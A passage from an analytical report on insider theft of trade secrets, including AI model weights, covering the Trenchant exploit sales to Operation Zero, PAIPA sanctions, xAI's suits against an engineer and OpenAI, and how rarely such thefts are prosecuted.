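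In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account in the name of John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that buys exploits and resells them. He agreed to sell the first tool for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Seven more contracts followed, each with an upfront payment and a promise of more money if he kept the tool working. One was worth $2 million. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, of which he collected about $1.3 million.

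Prosecutors said Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest prices on the open market. The broker apparently did not have to recruit him, so he was a self-motivated insider, although his buyer supplied a foreign state.

Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see all activity and logs on that network. According to the court record cited in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), he copied the tools to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant.

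### What he knew while he was still selling

| Date | The investigation | Williams |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Trenchant learns that a foreign broker has some of its code | Becomes general manager and oversees the company's inquiry |
| November 2024 | Trenchant meets the FBI, which starts its own investigation | Remains in charge of the company |
| February 2025 | Trenchant suspends a developer in London and later fires him | Breaks the news to the developer by video call |
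| June 2025 | The FBI is still investigating | Sells the eighth tool for $500,000 and buys a $1.5 million house |
| 2 July 2025 | FBI agents interview him | Explains how an insider could have taken the code |
| 6 August 2025 | Agents confront him with his contracts and payment receipts | Confesses |

In the July interview, Williams told the agents that the most likely culprit was someone with access to the network who had copied files to a phone or an external drive. He later admitted that he had taken files this way himself. The London developer denied taking anything, and prosecutors said Williams stood by while the man took the blame. At some point Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he still sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

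Williams kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him in July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had delivered the last tool a few days before the interview, so the later dealings were probably about payment. He moved the first $300,000 into a bank account in August and was expecting another $200,000.

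### The sentence and the losses

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts, each with a maximum sentence of ten years. Prosecutors asked for nine years in total. Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. She said that theft from such a company "necessarily implicates national security". Williams also forfeited $1.3 million, his house, cryptocurrency and a collection of watches. He will probably face deportation to Australia after prison.

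His employer's losses are uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice says Williams admitted to costing the company $35 million, but that figure seems to come from his own estimate for just two of the eight tools. Trenchant submitted its evidence of the damage under seal. Prosecutors wanted the full $35 million in restitution, but in May 2026 the court ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million Williams had already agreed to pay, Zero Day reported.

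Williams's prison term is more than seven times as long as Ding's, for convictions under the same section of the Economic Espionage Act. Williams had sold what he took, while nobody could show that Ding had passed his files to anyone.

### Why the threat of prison did not stop him

At his 2024 pay of about $775,000, 87 months in prison costs Williams $5.6 million in earnings. The $11.3 million in restitution brings the punishment to almost $17 million, without counting his career or the years away from his children. The contracts were worth $4 million. By Becker's formula, someone indifferent to risk would have refused them if the chance of that punishment was above about 24 per cent. If Williams expected never to be able to pay the restitution and counted only the lost earnings, the threshold rises to about 71 per cent.

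Williams may well have thought his chances of getting caught were far lower than either figure. He could read the logs, and he knew how to copy files without setting off an alarm. He seems to have had no trouble for two and a half years, until a warning came from outside the company when its code turned up with a foreign broker. A senior insider probably knows the penalties, but also knows how weak the monitoring is. If the real risk of detection is low, knowing that makes the threat of prison less frightening.

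The June 2025 sale is harder to explain, because by then he knew the FBI was looking for the thief. The firing of the London developer may have made him feel safer. He also had little to gain by stopping, since he already faced a long sentence for the first seven tools if agents identified him. An eighth sale added $500,000 to his income and probably not much to his punishment. The threat of prison is much less likely to stop someone who has been stealing for three years than to keep an honest employee from starting. An offer of leniency for confessing early might be more effective at that stage.

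Williams told the court that depression, anxiety and burnout helped explain his poor judgement, but he did not claim they caused his crimes. Prosecutors answered that he simply wanted more money, and pointed to more than $700,000 spent on holidays. Illness may have affected how he weighed the risks, but he negotiated prices, signed contracts and laundered the payments through several cryptocurrency accounts. Tyler thinks the threat of punishment can deter this type of planned, economically motivated crime.

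An AI lab would have less chance of catching someone like him. Williams went back to his buyer eight times, and he was caught because the code circulated among brokers. An insider who copied a set of model weights would need to sell them only once, and if the buyer ran the model privately, others might never have a chance to recognise it.

### Why prosecutors did not charge economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Williams only with theft of trade secrets, not with economic espionage under section 1831, despite the buyer's connection with the Russian state. They filed the charges in an information, a document that doesn't require a grand jury when the defendant agrees to plead guilty. The first count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2025) covers seven of the eight secrets. It alleges that Williams meant to benefit "someone other than the owner" and knew that the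 buyer was in Russia. Prosecutors do not have to show what he knew about the Russian government to prove this count.

An economic espionage charge would have required proof that Williams meant to help the Russian state or knew he was doing so. Operation Zero, the broker, is a private company that also has commercial customers. Williams's lawyer told the court there was no evidence that Williams knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to any government, and that prosecutors would have brought "different, more serious, charges" if they believed otherwise.

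The lawyer's argument about what Williams knew is not very convincing. Operation Zero openly advertised that it sold to the Russian government, and Williams had spent much of his career in the intelligence world, so a jury might have inferred that he knew. But prosecutors could have lost on that point at trial, and a trial could have forced the government to discuss sensitive hacking tools in open court. Those risks probably explain the lesser charge, though the Justice Department's announcements give no reason for it.

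The choice seems to have done little to limit the sentence, since the two theft counts allowed up to 20 years and the judge gave less than half of that. Ding's acquittal ten months later showed how easily a section 1831 charge can fail when the thief's connection to the state runs through a private company.

### How PAIPA works

A conviction in Washington does nothing to a broker in St Petersburg. PAIPA was meant for people like that. It applies to foreign individuals and companies, and officials rather than a jury decide whether they meet its tests, in four steps:

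1. Officials find that someone stole trade secrets from an American person or company on or after 5 January 2023, when the law took effect, and that the theft was significant.
2. They find that the theft has helped to create a serious threat to the country's security, foreign policy, economy or financial system, or will probably lead to one.
3. They identify the foreign persons responsible. These can be people or companies that knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it, those that gave it significant support, companies that either group owns or controls, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.
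4. They impose penalties. A company must receive at least five measures from a list of twelve, which includes an asset freeze, export restrictions and a ban on American investment. An individual faces an asset freeze and a ban on entering the United States.

To impose sanctions, the government doesn't have to prove that the thief meant to help a foreign government, the point on which the espionage case against Ding failed. It also doesn't need to have the accused in custody.

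### The first use, against Operation Zero

On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates called Special Technology Services under PAIPA. The same day, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American sanctions, added all three and four others to its main blacklist, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

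The four were Zelenyuk's assistant, another exploit brokerage, the man who runs it, and a Russian who officials believe belongs to the Trickbot cybercrime gang, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that OFAC acted under an older presidential order on cyber threats. Sanctions under that order freeze any of the target's property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with the target. The government could therefore have frozen Zelenyuk's assets without PAIPA. PAIPA mattered more in October, when the targets were investors rather than dealers in hacking tools.

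### The measures against Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding. They were his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, the startup programme that took a stake in it; two MiraclePlus investment funds; and a partnership that one of those funds wholly owns. By then the Justice Department was appealing Ding's acquittal of economic espionage, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

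OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out the same five restrictions for each of the two funds and the partnership:

| Measure | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Asset freeze | All transactions with the entity or its property under US jurisdiction, except importing goods |
| Loan limit | Loans or credit from US financial institutions of more than $10 million in any 12 months, with some exceptions |
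| Foreign exchange | Currency transactions under US jurisdiction in which the entity has an interest |
| Banking | Payments and transfers under US jurisdiction that involve the entity's interests |
| Investment ban | Americans investing in, or buying, significant amounts of its shares or debt |

Zhisuan and MiraclePlus itself also face the freeze, the currency and banking restrictions and the investment ban, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). OFAC's entries do freeze their assets, although a report carried by China Money Network (2026) described the list they are on as "non-blocking", meaning that it freezes no assets. The freeze already rules out nearly all business with Americans, so the other four measures probably add little. OFAC may have included them because the law requires at least five.

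Americans have until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates. OFAC gave no such grace period for Zhisuan.

The State Department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, a significant theft. Ding registered the company in October 2023, months after he finished the uploads, so the accusation must rest mainly on the claim that Zhisuan benefited. PAIPA covers only the uploads he made after 5 January 2023, but he took a second batch of secrets that spring.

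The case against MiraclePlus is weaker. Officials treated its seed money as significant support for the theft, although the programme agreed to invest about seven months after the main copying ended. EconoTimes points out that this does not establish that MiraclePlus took any of Google's material. MiraclePlus may not have known the material was stolen, since Ding had deceived it with a false reference. But he had also told investors he could replicate Google's platform, and a careful investor might have asked how he could do that.

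### Which buyers have a reason to care

Sanctions can hurt people whom American courts cannot reach if they want something from the United States, such as dollars, investors, customers or permission to visit. An intelligence service that buys stolen secrets for its own use needs none of these.

Operation Zero also depends little on America. It paid Williams in cryptocurrency, and one of its main customers is a government already under heavy American sanctions. Its associates in the Emirates and Uzbekistan are more exposed to sanctions, because banks there depend on access to dollars and are likely to avoid a blacklisted client. That could make it harder for the broker to resell tools abroad, but it would not stop Russian agencies from buying them at home.

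The sanctions may have more effect on future sellers like Williams than on Zelenyuk. Anyone in the United States who knowingly sells to Operation Zero now commits a separate crime that carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for a count of trade secret theft. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the goods were trade secrets. But the threat still depends on catching the seller, and Williams had already gone to great lengths to hide his identity and how he was paid.

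Zhisuan probably had little left to lose from sanctions, since an American court had already convicted its founder. MiraclePlus has more to lose. Its two funds presumably raise and invest most of their money inside China, since OFAC's list gives their alternative names as "RMB Fund I" and "RMB Fund II", after the Chinese currency. The listing of the management company matters more, because it makes raising money from Americans almost impossible. Start-ups may also turn MiraclePlus down if they hope to attract American investors or customers later.

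Other Chinese venture firms with American backers have the same reason to worry. If they feared losing access to dollars, they might ask where a founder's technology came from and refuse to fund stolen work. That would make theft less profitable for insiders like Ding, who need outside money to build a company. But some investors may prefer not to ask, and their scrutiny would do little to stop an insider who sells directly to a state.

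Large Chinese AI companies with foreign customers may have the most to lose from sanctions, but punishing them would also hurt Americans. In July 2026, American officials were considering sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate and noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Beijing promised "necessary measures" again after the October sanctions. MiraclePlus and Zhisuan were much easier targets because few American businesses depend on them.

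## Civil suits between AI companies: xAI against a former engineer and against OpenAI

Federal prosecutors charged Ding and Williams, and only the government could sanction their buyers, but the DTSA lets the owner of a stolen secret sue without waiting for officials to act. In August 2025 xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left to join OpenAI. Five days later Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Li to surrender his devices and stay out of generative AI work at xAI's competitors. xAI then also sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed that suit twice, the second time permanently.

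### What the owner must prove and can obtain

According to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the owner must show that it has a valid trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation is acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. Improper means include theft, deception and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not independent discovery or reverse engineering (studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works).

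An employee who steals files is therefore liable even if nobody opens them. A company that later hires the employee is liable only if it acquired, disclosed or used the secrets itself, or is legally responsible for someone who did.

Trade secret owners who sue have less to prove than prosecutors. They only have to persuade a jury that their account is more likely true than not, and they don't have to show that anyone meant to help a foreign government.

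The U.S. Code offers them several remedies:

| Remedy | What it does | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Stops the defendant from acting until a fuller hearing, usually within weeks | The owner will probably win, and faces harm that money could not repair |
| Seizure without notice | Officers take the stolen material before the defendant learns of the suit | Extraordinary circumstances, such as a defendant who would otherwise hide or destroy it; a hearing must follow within seven days |
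| Injunction | Forbids actual or threatened misappropriation for longer | It cannot keep people out of a job merely because of what they know |
| Damages | Cover the owner's loss and the thief's remaining gain, or a reasonable royalty | The owner proves the amount |
| Exemplary damages | Add up to twice the ordinary damages | The theft was wilful and malicious |
| Legal fees | Make the loser pay the winner's lawyers | Wilful and malicious theft, or a claim brought in bad faith |

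The exemplary damages matter a great deal for deterrence. If a rival gains $100 million from a stolen secret and ordinary damages equal that gain, a rival certain to lose in court would break even, so any chance of escaping makes the theft profitable. If the court adds exemplary damages of $200 million, the total is $300 million, and by Becker's formula the theft is no longer profitable once the chance of losing exceeds one in three.

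### Whether weights, code and training methods qualify

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li lists model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts (standing instructions that a company gives its model) and know-how among its trade secrets. The statute covers "all forms and types" of technical information, so none of these is excluded in principle.

Model weights are probably the easiest to defend as a trade secret, because they can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and a company can sell access to a model without revealing them. Unpublished source code is also a familiar kind of trade secret. Training methods are harder to defend, because researchers publish similar ideas and rivals may discover the same technique on their own.

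*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis of the xAI cases by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, lists proprietary training data, novel architecture choices and non-public code as protectable. It warns that AI companies tend to claim too much. Courts increasingly expect owners to identify their secrets precisely, and xAI's amended complaint against OpenAI was much more detailed than the original, even describing the cabling and cooling of xAI's data centres.

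Trade secret law requires owners to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets, even if those measures fail. xAI told the court that it checked employees' backgrounds, trained them in handling data, encrypted their devices and made them sign confidentiality agreements. It also made departing staff certify that they had returned everything. According to the complaint, none of this stopped Li, who had access to components across all of xAI's technology.

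In its answer to the later suit, OpenAI (2025) said that xAI had employees use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to those devices after the employees had left. Such evidence could weaken a trade secret claim at trial, because the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but Lin dismissed the case before trial. That requirement does not seem very demanding, since the jury in Ding's case found that Google had met it for documents that more than 160,000 people could open, so a company can meet it and still be easy to steal from.

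Information stops being a trade secret when it becomes generally known. An AI company that releases a model's weights publicly gives up its trade secret claim to them, but it may still have one to unreleased training data or methods. If a thief posts the weights online, the owner can sue the thief for the loss, but no court order can make the weights secret again. Emergency orders are therefore most useful while there are few copies and the owner knows who has them.

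Trade secret law also protects a model's weights better than its behaviour, which a competitor can copy by training its own model on the first model's answers (distillation). A company would have trouble calling those answers secret when any paying customer can read them, so it may have to rely on its terms of use instead. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports that Musk testified in a separate case that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

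### How xAI caught Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok. In June and July 2025 the company arranged two sales of his shares, worth about $7 million in total, and he received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleged that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. It also alleged that he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on 28 July. On his last day, 1 August, he certified in writing that he had returned all company documents.

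xAI found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent such transfers. The software had not prevented this one, and Li had been gone for ten days. Still, xAI took 17 days to find what it was looking for, while Google missed the point of Ding's uploads for 19 months and then needed an outside tip.

xAI sent Li a demand letter that day. He met its lawyers twice that week, with his own criminal lawyer present, and according to xAI he admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he agreed to let investigators search his accounts. xAI said that he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed on the day of the letter, and that he later said he could not remember it. These are xAI's allegations, filed before Li had answered them in court.

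| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after the alleged copying |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Li allegedly copies the files | 0 |
| 11 August | xAI finds the transfer and demands the files back | 17 |
| 27 August | FBI agents search Li's home, car and hotel room | 33 |
| 28 August | xAI sues Li | 34 |
| 2 September | Judge Lin issues a restraining order | 39 |

### What the court ordered

US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) is a draft by xAI that Judge Lin modified and signed. It gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts, for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to list every place where he had stored it. Judge Lin let xAI question Li under oath within ten days, much earlier than usual.

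The order barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information. Until then, he also could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's employees or customers. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Lin would issue some kind of order. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there.

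Lin could act this quickly partly because Li had signed an employment agreement. Most of the order protects "Confidential Information" as that agreement defined it, which covers much more than trade secrets. Nobody had to decide which files were trade secrets, the way jurors did with 105 documents in Ding's trial.

The criminal investigation complicated the suit. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves, and Li's lawyers argued that telling xAI where its files were could help convict him. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. A company that involves the FBI may therefore wait longer to learn where its files went, which is what it most urgently needs to know. Refusing to answer is also risky for the employee, because the other side in a civil case can ask the court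 to infer that the answers would have hurt the employee's case.

The restraining order was due to expire on 7 October, and Lin later set a hearing on a longer injunction for 2 December 2025. The dismissal of the suit against OpenAI did not end xAI's separate suit against Li.

### Why the claims against OpenAI failed

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer, as part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code. Both had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the recruiter had sent Li a link to what xAI believed was cloud storage the day before he copied the files.

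OpenAI answered that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, in a folder that Li could not upload files to. It also pointed out that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture deleted the code before starting his new job.

Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but had given no facts to suggest that OpenAI encouraged the copying, received the files or used them. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) reported that xAI had until 17 March to file an amended complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence, but Lin refused and said it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg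 Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

Lin dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June without allowing another, so xAI could revive the case only by appealing. xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. By then Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX, according to KQED (2026).

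xAI's early success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Because he never started work there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used his files through him. Beck Reed Riden treats this as a tactical problem for companies that want to sue both the employee and the new employer. For a lab that mainly wants to protect its secrets, though, it is a good outcome. Keeping the files out of a rival's hands is worth more than a claim for damages after the rival has used them.

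The larger difficulty is proving that a rival has used stolen code or methods, because the evidence is probably inside the rival's own systems, and a company usually cannot demand to see it until its suit has survived a motion to dismiss. Owners have got around this by pointing to evidence visible from outside. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company won an injunction against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The start-up had also put its radar in the same unusual position on the roof as WeRide had. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the rival's software had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's.

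AI companies release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. Stolen weights might be easier to recognise than a stolen method, because a copied model would tend to repeat the original's unusual mistakes, at least until the thief trained it further. A training technique copied from a document might leave no visible trace.

OpenAI says it requires new employees to agree not to bring confidential information from earlier jobs. Under Lin's rulings, companies benefit from this kind of precaution, because a company that never obtains or uses the stolen files is very hard to sue successfully. The rulings may also discourage some companies from asking how a new hire solved a problem so quickly.

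### Changing jobs in California

In some states, an employer can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee will inevitably use the former employer's secrets. California rejects this theory. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court held that the theory would turn a confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for competitors, which California law does not allow. *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) established that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. The owner must show that the defendant acquired it improperly, disclosed it or used it.

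The order against Li was compatible with this because xAI accused him of taking files. Lin's restriction on his work was not based on what he had learned in 17 months at xAI, and it would end once the files were gone. An engineer who leaves with only what they remember can usually start work at a rival immediately.

This gap in a lab's protection matters because a few sentences about which training approach failed could save a competitor months of work. But AI companies benefit from the freedom to hire. OpenAI noted in its answer that several of xAI's founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A lab that wants to protect what its researchers know will have to persuade them to stay, or tell fewer of them its most valuable results.

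### Who has reason to fear a suit

Ding was sentenced more than four years after his first upload, whereas Li was under a court order 39 days after the alleged copying, without a grand jury, a trial or a verdict. Prosecutors can also move quickly, as when FBI agents searched Li's home before xAI sued. But agents can seize only the devices they find. A civil order can forbid someone to use or share any copy, and a person who ignores it risks jail for contempt.

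A civil suit can threaten an employee even where prosecutors decline to bring charges, and an engineer who plans to stay in the United States has a lot to lose from one. Li had about $7 million, a doctorate from Stanford and an offer from a leading AI company. Within weeks he had lost the offer and was paying lawyers to defend him in two legal matters.

These consequences were predictable, but by xAI's account they did not stop the engineer. He may have expected that deleting his logs would protect him, in which case the likelihood of detection again mattered more than the penalty. The suit probably did more to contain the damage than the threat of a suit had done to prevent it. His case may have deterred other engineers, but nobody has measured that.

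An insider who has already moved to China, as Ding planned to, has less to fear from a civil suit. A recruited insider who stays in California can still lose money and a career, but a court order against that person would not recover files already sent to a foreign intelligence service.

An injunction can deter a rival company more than damages. If a court found that a model contained stolen code and barred the rival from offering the model to American customers, the lost sales could exceed any likely award. This threat depends on the rival having American customers and the code's owner finding the kind of evidence that xAI lacked.

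### Motorola against a Chinese rival

*Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* tested civil law against a foreign company, the Chinese radio manufacturer Hytera. While struggling to develop its own digital radios, Hytera hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who downloaded thousands of documents and files, including source code, before they left. Hytera then sold radios that were "functionally indistinguishable" from Motorola's, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*.

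Motorola sued in 2017 for trade secret theft and copyright infringement, and a jury awarded it $764.6 million. The trial judge cut that to $543.7 million and denied a permanent injunction. Both companies appealed. In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered the trial court to recalculate the copyright damages and reconsider the injunction. But it upheld the $407 million trade secret award, as Taft's *Federal Court Says Trade Secrets Protections Do Not Stop at the Border* reported. About a third of that award was ordinary damages, and the rest was exemplary damages.

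Much of the money was for radios that Hytera had sold outside the United States. Maslon's *Court Ruling Extends Reach of the DTSA* explains that the judges treated Hytera's marketing of the radios at American trade shows as misappropriation in the United States. Motorola could therefore claim for the worldwide sales that this marketing had furthered.

Other appeals courts don't have to follow the decision. Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024) criticises the judges for too readily applying a criminal law provision to civil claims, and argues that the result is inconsistent with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. Samplin and Hart (2024), in *Questions Linger About DTSA's Scope After Motorola Ruling*, note that no federal appeals court had addressed the question before.

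Motorola had more trouble collecting money from Hytera than winning the judgment. Hytera put about $56 million in royalties into escrow in 2023, but only after the trial court held it in contempt for failing to pay. A judgment is worth most against a company that has assets in the United States or wants to keep selling there. If the company is willing to leave the American market, the trade secret owner may have to ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the judgment.

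The case also shows how slow a civil suit becomes once the emergency stage is over. Seven years passed between Motorola's complaint and the appeal ruling, longer than Ding's case took from the first upload to the sentence. A rival could use a stolen AI model for its entire commercial life in that time.

### Why a state service offers nothing to sue for

A Chinese AI company that sold American customers a model built on stolen weights would be in much the same position as Hytera. But an intelligence service that ran those weights in its own data centre would have no sales on which to base an award, no product for a court to ban, and no reason to exhibit at an American trade show.

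Foreign governments are generally immune from suits in American courts. One exception covers commercial activity, but secretly using a stolen model for military or intelligence work would probably not qualify.

When model weights are stolen for a foreign state, the owner's best chance is to sue the employee who copies them, an American firm that stores them, or a company that later sells something built with them. If state hackers take the weights directly and the government keeps them for its own use, there may be no such person or company to sue.

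## How often trade secret theft is prosecuted, and the China Initiative's attempt to raise the odds

Ding, Williams and Zheng were all caught, so their cases are a poor guide to how often thieves are caught, and nobody knows how many thefts take place. American prosecutors bring about nine cases a year under the EEA and win most of them. Convicted thieves typically get probation or a year or two in prison.

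The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, tried to deter theft for China's benefit by bringing more cases. The number of trade secret prosecutions hardly changed. Many of the programme's cases were against academics accused of failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding, and some of the best known collapsed.

### Nine cases a year

A chapter of a legal treatise, *§ 5.04 Prosecutions Under the EEA*, lists 206 prosecutions between 1996 and 2019. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covers court filings for 190 cases with 276 defendants between 1996 and 2020. Kim, a lawyer, did the research with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation that campaigns against racial profiling.

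| Period | Cases a year | Defendants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Obama administration | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Obama administration | 9.0 | 13.1 |
| First three years of the Trump administration | 9.3 | 16.3 |

The case figures are averages from the treatise's list, which starts in 1997, and the defendant figures are Kim's. The two sets of cases don't match exactly, but together they suggest that prosecutors named more people in each case without bringing many more cases. Some of those people were out of reach. Kim found 17 defendants who were abroad when prosecutors publicly charged them and who have had no court proceedings since.

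The law firm Perkins Coie found a similar average for the Obama years, 8.6 cases a year. The pace does not seem to have picked up recently. By about August of the 2026 fiscal year, TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that tracks federal prosecutions, had recorded only six prosecutions and three convictions for theft of trade secrets.

Economic espionage charges are much rarer. They account for 18 of the 206 prosecutions in the treatise, or about 9 per cent. Kim counted 31 defendants charged with economic espionage out of 276, and 20 of the 31 were also charged with ordinary trade secret theft. Prosecutors can still win these cases, as they did in November 2025, when a jury in western New York convicted a fibre laser expert (Justice Department, 2025). But *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions* (Ritti, 2026) reviewed nearly three decades of prosecutions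 and found that the elements separating economic espionage from ordinary theft are hard to establish.

Defendants who do appear in court usually lose. Kim found that 70 per cent of those whose cases had finished were guilty of trade secret theft, 10 per cent of fraud and 1 per cent of another serious crime. Another 2 per cent admitted only to false statements or similar offences that arose from the investigation. The remaining 16 per cent were acquitted or had every charge dropped. Only one of the 249 defendants released on bail fled the country, perhaps because courts commonly take a defendant's passport.

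### What a conviction costs

Kim found that defendants with Western names received an average sentence of 12 months, and about half of them got probation and no prison time. Defendants of Chinese descent received 27 months on average, and 80 per cent went to prison. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a summary by a Stanford research centre, reports a similar gap of about a year among defendants who went to prison. Kim could not control for the value of what each person stole, so more serious thefts may explain part of the difference.

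Trade secret thieves therefore receive sentences similar to those of other white-collar offenders. Semisch (2019), in *What Does Federal Economic Crime Really Look Like?*, a report for the US Sentencing Commission, gives an average sentence of 23 months across all the economic crimes it covers, from embezzlement to credit card fraud. Trade secret cases also appear to be unusual. Of the 6,068 people sentenced for economic crimes in the 2017 fiscal year, only eight fell into the report's intellectual property category, though some trade secret cases may be counted in other categories.

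A few sentences are far longer. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, got 188 months at age 74, and Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's technology to Chinese companies, got 144 months and had to forfeit $27.8 million, according to the National Law Review. An engineer considering a theft could reasonably expect anything from probation to 15 years.

Much of this variation comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, which tie the recommended term mainly to the victim's financial loss. Loss is an awkward measure when the owner still has the stolen files and the thief has not yet used them. *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition*, a paper from Georgetown's law school, argues that the emphasis on money ignores national security and makes sentences for China-linked theft too short and too unpredictable. The paper may be right about the guidelines, but longer sentences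 would probably deter few people while most thieves are so unlikely to be caught.

### The thefts nobody counts

Economic espionage costs the American economy between $19 billion and $445 billion a year, according to estimates in Kim's earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018). The Washington Times (2019) reported an official estimate of $225 billion to $600 billion for China's theft of intellectual property alone. These ranges are so wide that the figures are closer to guesses than measurements.

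Even the lowest loss estimate, $19 billion a year, implies that most thieves never face charges. If the average theft costs its victim $100 million, almost three times the loss Williams admitted causing his employer, there are 190 thefts a year. Nine prosecutions would then give a thief about a 5 per cent chance of facing charges. If the average theft is smaller, there are more thefts and the chance is lower still. The risk would reach the 30 per cent threshold that Tyler cites only if there were no more than about 30 thefts a year in the whole country.

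With a 5 per cent chance of prosecution, an 80 per cent chance of conviction if prosecuted and a two-year sentence, the expected time in prison is about one month. This estimate ignores legal fees and a ruined career, which for an AI researcher could easily be worse than the prison term.

Public lists of incidents do not fill the gap. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains 152 publicly reported instances but leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property suits that American companies had brought against Chinese entities. Many of those suits presumably concerned patents or trademarks, but their number suggests that many disputes over technology never become criminal cases.

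### Why companies keep quiet

Some thefts go unnoticed, as Ding's nearly did. Companies that discover a theft still have reasons not to report it to the FBI, and there is no reliable figure for how many stay silent.

Publicity is the most obvious reason. Customers, investors and would-be thieves learn from a prosecution that the company's security failed. The research that SCCEI summarises found that victims' share prices react to news of these cases. Ding's trial exposed Google's security failures in open court. Similar evidence might be very damaging to an AI company that has promised governments or investors to guard its model weights.

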